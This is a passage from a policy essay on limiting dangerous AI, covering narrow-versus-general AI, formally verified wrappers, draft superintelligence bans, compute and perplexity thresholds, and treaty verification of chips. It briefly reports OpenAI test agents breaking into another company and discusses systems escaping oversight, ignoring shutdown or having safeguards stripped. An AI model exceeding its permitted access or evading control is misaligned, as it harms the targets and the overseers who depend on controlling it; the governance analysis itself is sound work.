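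The proof takes a few lines once a reader accepts the assumptions, so the assumptions matter far more. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test it. The paper lists what the sorting software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In November 2026, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as something researchers were building, so there is no finished system to compare with ordinary models.

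LawZero also wants the Predictor's probabilities to be consistent with each other. Suppose there is a 20% chance of heavy rain, and a cellar has a 50% chance of flooding if it rains heavily and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a flood is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%, and a consistent system would also give 14% if someone asked about the flood directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models break even simpler rules of probability. Current models would therefore be a poor substitute for the Predictor.

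A short program could turn the Predictor into an agent by querying it about which of a hundred actions was most likely to make money, carrying out that action and repeating the process. Bengio and colleagues exclude such systems and deliberate misuse from their guarantee, and LawZero is itself researching agentic versions. Anyone who obtained a copy of the Predictor could also run it without the software that withholds dangerous answers.

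Scientist AI would not satisfy a strict policy of building only specialised systems, because it would answer questions about anything. It is an attempt to make general AI safe by removing its goals.

### Systems with mathematically checked limits

Developers can prove that a program will never do certain things. They state the property exactly, for example that the program sends no command after an operator presses stop. They then write a proof, and a computer checks every step. Unlike testing, which covers only a sample of what the program might do, the proof covers every case that fits its assumptions.

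Such a proof is difficult for a large neural network, so one option is to prove something about the ordinary software around it. Aguirre calls this software a "wrapper" in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. For instance, a hospital could connect an AI model to a drug pump through a small program that is proven never to order more than a set maximum dose, whatever the model recommends.

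The limit no longer applies if someone connects the model directly to the pump. The proof also does not protect against a badly chosen property, such as a maximum dose that is safe for adults but deadly for infants, or against a pump that breaks.

Aguirre hoped that AI would make longer proofs practical, and it has become much better at writing them. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

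Length is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was when Aguirre wrote in 2025. Deciding what to prove is still hard. Mathematicians have had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but no one has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to do no harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that held up against a powerful AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI do what people intend. For now, proofs are most useful for simple limits such as doses, permissions and off-switches.

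### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft relies on company policy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wants to build systems that far exceed people in particular fields. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that would tend to be specific to one domain, with "real restrictions on autonomy". In a news story carried by LexisNexis, he said that specialist models, such as AI that develops molecules, could achieve superhuman performance with "virtually no existential risk whatsoever". This seems too confident, given how quickly Urbina and colleagues used drug-discovery software to design poisons.

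Suleyman's plan was never limited to specialised systems. Alongside AI for medicine and clean energy, he wanted to give everyone an AI companion to help them learn, act and be productive, which is a very general task.

His main evidence was MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage the system would have in a hospital. MAI-DxO also depends on general-purpose AI. It directs other models through a diagnosis, and it got its best score with OpenAI's o3.

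Microsoft has since moved further from the original idea. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven new models in June. Some do one job, such as transcribing speech, but the flagship is a general reasoning model and another writes code as an agent. *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes training the company's models to make agents for particular firms and tasks. The medical model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic is closer to the 2025 proposal. It was still in development in August, when GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reported that the team's priority was to build both good general models and good specialised ones.

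Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI. In September 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct that sets out a chain of command and constraints for its models (Herrera, *Microsoft AI chief*, 2026). The code centres on human control, which Microsoft could pursue with general-purpose models as well as specialised ones.

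Microsoft's managers can drop the domain limits at any time, and competition gives them a reason to. Suleyman admits that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Microsoft's interest in agents fits the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents earn more and learn better than tools.

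Companies earn more when they remove people from decisions, because people are slow. If a person's approval takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. In general, if people account for a fraction *h* of the time, a faster AI can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. As the AI speeds up, people account for a larger share of the remaining time, so a company gains more by removing them.

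People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the computer did most of the playing, but people still helped a lot by choosing among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

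Agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100°C at which a plastic fails. With evenly spaced measurements, it needs about 100 to find the temperature to within one degree. An agent that chooses each test can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only seven. In some simple problems, cutting the error to *ε* takes about 1/*ε* examples from a fixed set but only about log(1/*ε*) well-chosen ones.

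DeepMind's AlphaGo benefited from this freedom. It reached the level of a professional Go player by studying human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself and trying moves that were not in those games.

The market has moved towards agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this partly to user demand. It adds that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this.

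But Gwern's argument is more about autonomy than generality. AlphaGo could still only play Go after all its practice. A policy of building only specialised AI could allow some narrow agents, such as one that controls a data centre's cooling, and so keep part of the advantage Gwern describes.

Companies also have a commercial reason to build general models, because they can train one and then adapt it for many customers. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft model tuned for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times more efficient. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, told GeekWire that choosing a cheaper model of equal quality is "a no-brainer". Customers may therefore prefer a specialised product, but Microsoft makes it by tuning a broader model, which a strict narrow-only policy would forbid.

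Drexler thinks people can stay in charge without slowing everything down if they set the goals and monitor the results from outside the fastest part of the process. He also expects competition to give organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions. This is plausible for a company that automates its deliveries while its directors still set the budget. It is less reassuring for systems that can do damage quickly. OpenAI was monitoring its agents, but the alarm came only after they had broken into another company.

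Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. He describes a pressure that laws would have to overcome, but he does not show that they must fail.

### Tools that help people build agents

A tool with broad knowledge may recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* explains that the best plan for achieving a goal should make good use of every available resource, and the AI itself is one of the most valuable. For example, a firm that asks how to cut its warehouse costs might get a plan that begins by giving the AI control of the stock system. The tool needs no ambition to suggest this, because that plan may be the cheapest.

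A coding tool can help more directly, since any competent coding assistant can write a basic program for turning a chatbot into an agent. This short program sends the model a goal, carries out the action in the reply, reports what happened and repeats.

This is a serious weakness in proposals that remove autonomy but keep generality, including Scientist AI. Narrow models largely avoid it. AlphaFold, for example, cannot recommend a business plan or write software.

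Some critics also complain that "tool AI" is only a new name for safe AI. If a tool is defined as a system that people can control, telling developers to build tools doesn't explain how to make a system controllable. This is a fair criticism of Suleyman, who says that Microsoft's systems "must remain tools" in the same announcement that introduces an agentic coding model. It is less fair when the definition names something developers can leave out, such as the ability to act without approval.

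Even the circular definition can be useful in law. A government could require companies to show that a product is controllable before they sell it, just as aircraft makers and drug companies must show that their products are safe. Engineers would still have to work out how to meet the standard.

### Liability and licensing

Companies choose agents partly because other people bear some of the risk. Suppose an agent saves a company $1 million a year compared with a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, its expected cost is $2 million a year, which is more than the agent saves, so the tool is the better choice. If the victims bear the loss, the company will prefer the agent.

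Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, and lighter treatment for systems that lack one of those three properties. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The difference in treatment would give companies a financial reason to keep their products limited.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one, and there may be nobody left to sue after a real catastrophe.

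Licensing has the advantage of applying before harm occurs. A regulator could also license connections between systems, so that a company would need new approval before attaching a protein model to a general-purpose agent. This would address the easiest way to get around a narrow design, but it would create a lot of work because developers constantly connect models to new software.

### What a narrow-only policy would keep and lose

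Weather forecasting would be unaffected. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its specialised model GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. This shows that forecasters can have excellent AI without a general-purpose model. It does not show that a specialised model would beat a general-purpose one at forecasting, because the conventional system was software that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. Protein prediction is in a similar position, and Aguirre observes that many of the systems that already outperform people are narrow.

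A strict policy would let hospitals keep some diagnostic AI, such as a model that only reads X-rays, but it would remove MAI-DxO in the form that scored 85%, because that version relied on o3. A looser policy that allowed general-purpose models inside specialised products would keep MAI-DxO, but it would also keep most of the risks of general-purpose models, since somebody would still have to build them.

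Research mathematics would lose the most. Specialised systems once led in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini solved five of the six problems directly from the ordinary text, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

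General-purpose models have since gone far beyond school contests. A December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In computer science, finding a faster method for working out the cheapest way to connect a network had been an open problem for decades until Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one in November 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and credited the main ideas entirely to AI.

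Aguirre wrote in 2025, before these results, that people "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. His policy would give up less than a strict narrow-only policy, because he would allow general systems that answer questions without acting. It is unclear whether such systems could have produced the same mathematics. Developers might also build specialised mathematical models that catch up with general ones, but the Olympiad results suggest that broad training helps even with a narrow subject.

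Aguirre's stronger argument is that people can wait. If AGI has an enormous benefit that tools cannot provide, a later generation can still have it once developers know how to build AGI safely. That is a good reason to wait for new theorems, but it is harder to accept for medicine, where he concedes that slower progress towards cures would be "a real cost", because many people who are ill now would not live to benefit.

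## Drafting a prohibition and its exemptions

Aguirre's advice to wait works only if rival developers wait too, so people who accept it usually want a law. Its drafters have to decide what to forbid, how to measure the limit, what to exempt, who applies the rules, how to punish offenders and how the ban ends.

Four drafts differ on nearly all of these points. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026, two weeks after Sobel introduced his in Britain. Sobel's bill originated as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted from the introduced bill matches ControlAI's draft. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis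 and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty for the whole world with a commentary on each article. Aguirre's proposal, the simplest of the four, sets one limit on the computation used to train a system and another on the computation used to run it.

| | Sanders and Casar | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Developing or deploying superintelligence. For now, work on advanced AI too | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Automating AI research | Training above a limit. Research that leads towards superintelligence | Training or running AI above a limit |
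| Numeric limits | 10²⁵ FLOP, for the temporary pause | None | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for further training of a finished model. Approval needed above 10²² | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running |
| Narrow AI | Outside the ban, but inside the pause if large enough | No specific exemption | Encouraged. Some projects may exceed the limits with permission | Allowed below the limits |
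| Who decides | A new federal department | The Home Secretary | The United States and China | National regulators |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, "corporate death penalty" | Up to life in prison, fines of £18 million or 10% of turnover | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action | Strict liability for the riskiest systems |
| End | None for the ban. The pause ends when the department is ready | None | None, but a country can leave with 12 months' notice | When countries agree to lift the limits |

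### What to forbid

A ban on releasing dangerous systems would interfere least with research, but it would apply too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which a ban on releases would not have covered. All four drafts therefore restrict development as well.

Under ControlAI's draft, a person could commit the development offence by trying to build superintelligence or by recklessly ignoring the risk of doing so. A court would presume the risk was substantial if the work had materially improved one of four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. The draft also bans the automation of AI research, but a company could comply by having a person approve the aims and methods before each important stage.

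Scher and colleagues would restrict more research than anyone else. Their treaty would prohibit research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across many sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on computation would fail without such restrictions, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. Their precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company. American courts have never settled whether this automatic secrecy is constitutional.

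A ban on possessing powerful models would be hard to enforce because many are already on people's computers. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, so they limit further training instead. They do restrict the possession of chips, and would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the main limit with a small private cluster would be very slow.

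Under ControlAI's proposal, courts would confiscate a convicted developer's model, data, code and hardware, and normally destroy them. The new department proposed by Sanders and Casar would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes people could still destroy it.

### Defining superintelligence by what it could do

The most direct definition describes the harm a system could cause. ControlAI's draft covers a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The American bill includes a similar test.

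Definitions like these stay relevant when developers invent new techniques, but nobody can apply them with confidence until the system exists. A prosecutor would have to prove that a program could defeat the police, and if it could, the prosecution would probably come too late to stop it. The British definition also depends on the strength of the defenders, so a program could stop being a superintelligence because the police had improved their computer security.

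A comparison with human ability is easier to test, but small changes in wording can greatly change which systems it covers. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill covers AGI because it includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill itself may cover only systems that exceed human performance. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the text as covering systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes a system that exceeds human ability.

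OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the legislation, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, Axios reported. If he was right, the summary's wording would outlaw a product already on sale, while the narrower wording might still allow it.

ControlAI's precursor skills allow earlier action, because testers can measure how well today's models hack long before any of them could overpower a government. But skills overlap, so a model that gets better at finding faults in its owner's code also gets better at finding them in other people's. ControlAI anticipated this, and its draft bill would have the government require precautions against abilities that carry over into the four skills. Strictly enforced, the bill could therefore hold general-purpose models at roughly their present level, a much wider ban than its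 title suggests.

### Setting a limit on computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit computation instead because a regulator can check it in advance.

Training an ordinary language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of words, or pieces of words, in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion values on 10 trillion words or pieces of words therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prohibit that run. The American pause would not apply to it, since that pause starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Stan. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a developer to use more than 150 times as much computation.

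These gaps reflect different ideas of caution. Scher and colleagues set their limit below DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. They compare setting a limit below existing models with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the great powers to scrap warships they already had. Aguirre's limit allows models trained with much more compute than GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and he relies on licensing to control dangerous models below that limit.

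His limit on running AI addresses a gap left by a training limit, since a developer can get more out of a finished model by running it faster or by running many copies that cooperate. A system running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would use about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and the same chips would take 116 days to reach his training limit.

Developers can save time by using less precise arithmetic, so Scher and colleagues' limits on computation count either the actual operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher. But the limits seem to leave a gap, because they apply to each training run separately and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. On a literal reading, a developer could fine-tune the same model eleven times, using just under 10²² FLOP each time, and pass the 10²³ FLOP limit in total without approval. A better rule would add up all the computation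 ever used to train a model.

Even a well-worded limit on training computation covers some harmless models, such as a very large weather model, and misses dangerous ones that need little computation. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having their treaty presume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An investigator would have to prove only the amount of computation, so the law could be enforced before a dangerous system existed. But a meteorologist who failed to get permission for a large weather model would also be treated like someone trying to build a superintelligence.

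### Using perplexity instead

OpenAI has suggested measuring the models themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported in November 2026 that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, want companies to agree on a series of limits. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure.

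Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, the perplexity is the *n*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*). For example, if a model gave the words of a two-word phrase probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, its perplexity would be the square root of 64, which is 8, as if it had been guessing between eight equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction, so a legal limit would set a minimum perplexity.

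Developers can forecast this score quite well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's result on a closely related measure from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A regulator could therefore apply the limit before a large training run. The limit would also still cover an efficient model trained on fewer chips.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expected a limit to push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A company could stop improving a model's predictions and instead train it to complete computer tasks, which might make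 it much better at hacking while hardly changing its perplexity.

Kaplan's objection is strong because the systems that caused the 2026 incidents were dangerous for what they did, and predicting text was only part of their ability to do it. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several warning signs. It would not help with narrow biology models, since a protein predictor has no perplexity score on ordinary text.

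### The objection that superintelligence does not exist

A critic could say that lawmakers cannot sensibly ban something nobody has built. Criminal law has to define what is forbidden, and no one knows which experiment would produce superintelligence. An early ban might stop a lot of harmless work and still miss the dangerous project.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, thinks waiting is the greater mistake. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He told California Insider that countries should prohibit AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". If superintelligence means that, a government has to act before a system escapes human oversight, because it could not count on being able to confiscate it afterwards.

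Lawmakers have restricted technologies before they were widely used. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which countries agreed in 1995, before such weapons were in general use. Britain also bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A government committee under Mary Warnock recommended this rule in 1984, and scientists did not come close to the limit until 2016. The rule came up in January 2026, when the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

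These cases show that an early ban is possible. They do less to answer the complaint about vagueness, because a 14-day limit is easy to check and engineers can usually tell what a laser is for. The more enforceable parts of the AI drafts concern things that already exist, such as chips, training runs and hacking skills. That largely answers the objection, but it means the law would restrict present-day AI to prevent a future kind.

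### How the drafts treat narrow AI

The MIRI treaty has the most detailed exemptions. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance general abilities.

A group of hospitals could train a model to find tumours in scans without telling anyone, provided the training used less than 10²² FLOP. Many specialised systems would fall below this threshold. If AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, for example, it needed about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold.

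The hospitals would have to submit their code and data in advance for any run above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could make approval the normal outcome for medical projects and even let them exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. It could do the same for self-driving cars and safety tests.

This is a serious attempt to protect useful AI, but the hospitals would lose time and privacy. Foreign inspectors could examine patients' scans, though only under supervision and without taking copies away. The hospitals could train models only with techniques on an approved list. A researcher who invented a better technique for reading scans would have to get it onto the list before using it in a large training run, because the same technique might improve a general-purpose model.

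The exemptions are designed to prevent superintelligence, so they do little about misuse. A small model for designing toxins could fall below every limit.

ControlAI's draft has no specific exemption for narrow AI, and intending to produce benefits is no defence. The makers of a protein predictor would still be safe from prosecution because it has none of the precursor skills. The makers of a specialised program that breaks into a company's network to find its weaknesses might be prosecuted, even if the company had hired someone to run it, because they would be trying to improve the program's hacking. The definition of dangerous technology is also broad. It mentions vehicles capable of causing physical harm, so a court might have to decide whether it covers software that designs cars autonomously. But the draft requires the government to keep its precautions proportionate to the risk, which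 ministers could use to protect harmless projects.

The American ban would not cover narrow systems, because they do not match people across many tasks. The pause, as Stan describes it, applies to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so it would include a specialised model of that size, though few are close to it. Aguirre's limits also apply to narrow systems, but hardly any would reach them.

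A rule that depends on who is using a system can become a total ban if the company cannot reliably tell permitted users from prohibited ones. In June 2026, the US government issued an order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As a result, everyone temporarily lost access, including the Americans whom the order did not target. The same could happen with an exemption for medical research if a company could not tell which customers were doing it.

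### Who applies the rules

Technical limits go out of date, so every draft has to give someone the power to change them. In the MIRI treaty, that power belongs mainly to an executive council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. They must agree on every new policy, and either can veto the technical body. The council's membership reflects where most advanced AI comes from, but it also means that a hospital in Brazil could need permission from both governments. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

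ControlAI's proposal would give most of the power to the Home Secretary, who could make many of the detailed rules without a vote in Parliament unless members objected. Adding a new precursor skill would require a vote. Before setting precautions for developers, the Home Secretary would have to publish reasons for thinking them adequate and no stricter than necessary, and review that assessment at least every six months. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no law.

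In the United States, a new cabinet-level department would monitor advanced systems and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command. A board of experts would advise it. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

ControlAI's draft does not punish work done entirely outside Britain. The law would still apply if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, so a London company that moved its training abroad to avoid it would also have to move much of its management and engineering. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, and the draft obliges the government to seek one. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to pursue such an agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group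 of large economies in 2027, according to The Next Web's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026).

### Penalties

ControlAI proposes a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and for automating AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, that would be £1 billion plus up to about £1.4 million a day. A company that expected to earn trillions from superintelligence might accept the fine, so the threat of prison for its directors probably matters more.

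Sanders and Casar would allow up to 20 years in prison, which they compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Severe penalties can encourage people to hide accidents. A researcher who finds that a model has unexpectedly become good at hacking may say nothing if reporting it could lead to prison. ControlAI's draft addresses this by requiring the government to set up protection for people who took proper precautions and report accidental results. It also protects whistleblowers.

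The draft's clause on fines for developers who ignore the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's duty to carry out reviews. As written, the fine would attach to an offence that does not exist. Lawyers can easily correct this, but a company facing a billion-pound fine would look for mistakes like it.

A treaty has to deal with governments as well as companies. Under the MIRI draft, each country would make the banned work illegal within its borders. If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or attack its data centres.

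### How a ban ends

The American bill would make the ban on superintelligence permanent and the pause on other advanced AI temporary. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them and having the department set weak rules.

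ControlAI's draft has no expiry date, so Parliament would have to repeal it to end the prohibition. Aguirre would let countries raise or remove his limits by agreement once they had good evidence of safety.

Scher and colleagues expect their ban to last as long as the danger, possibly for decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They would then want a single project under international supervision. It is hard to see how experts could reach that agreement without testing the methods on something close to superintelligence, which the treaty forbids. Progress with weaker systems would help, but someone would still have to judge whether it carried over to stronger ones.

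A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and the remaining members could still attack any attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to make effective. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

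## Verifying and enforcing a prohibition

A country that stayed in an AI treaty and cheated in secret would be harder to deal with than one that openly withdrew, as North Korea did from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fear of such cheating could also stop rivals from signing. Researchers have therefore put a lot of work into verification, or ways for one party to check that another is following a rule. Most of this work concerns a capability ban enforced through limits on training, like the MIRI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

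### Why training is easier to police than use

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its treaty, estimates that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. A few chips fit in a cupboard, while 100,000 need a very large building and as much electricity as a town.

Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. Governments would therefore have to watch every small cluster that could run the model, which is why Barnett thinks it would be far easier never to train it.

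The treaty therefore lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that those models could speed up work on superintelligence much. That assumption is less safe now that general-purpose models have supplied the main ideas for new algorithms. A model that could do AI research well might find better training methods without any large training run.

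A strict policy of building only specialised AI would be harder to enforce than a capability ban if it also outlawed the general-purpose models that people have already downloaded. A full ban would have the same problem. Data centres would be simple to inspect, because every AI chip should be off, but the ban would do little about models on people's own computers.

### Counting new chips

Inspectors would start at the chip factories, because there are few of them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

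Much of this could begin with existing methods. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are easier to smuggle than missiles, so inspectors would also need production records. Barnett wants new chips to work only if their location is verified, but this needs more development. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined state.

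Factory checks would fail if chipmaking spread to many more places. China already has a growing supply chain of its own. Even so, Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

### Gathering existing chips

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the treaty's limit of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A university with 50 chips might have to send them to a bigger site and use them over the internet. Owners would have to treat broken chips as working ones until an official certified their destruction.

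Officials can already order owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, and pay people to hand chips over. These basic tools work best on honest companies. Smuggled chips may have no paperwork, armies may refuse to declare theirs, and a government that expects a ban could build up a secret stock beforehand. Barnett points out that the number of missing chips matters more than the share. If officials found 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% might still be enough for a large training run.

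### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors then have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data with each other during training than when running a model. Connecting them with slow cables would therefore prevent most training while leaving services such as ChatGPT available.

A more flexible system would let operators train permitted models and prove what they had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The operator declares each job, and a trusted computer repeats part of it to check whether the results match. Sensors measure electricity use to show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Devices that intercept data between chips, or security features inside the chips, could provide other checks.

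Companies and armies will not want to show rivals their models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) suggests using cryptographic commitments to avoid this. The operator's equipment turns a file into a short code that does not reveal the contents, and inspectors keep the code. Later the operator loads the file in a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. If the file produces the same code, it is the original. A program then tests the file and reports only whether it obeyed the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting such evidence where a cluster connects to the outside world.

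Human inspection is ready now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tried confidential testing with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until research advances, and Barnett wrote a year later that the methods still had to move beyond prototypes. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could build monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. If inspectors cannot trust the monitoring, the treaty's fallback is to switch the chips off, which would end every service they provide.

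### Looking for hidden sites

Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that, as the computing power needed for a forbidden project falls, searching for hidden chips is the first part of verification to become unworkable.

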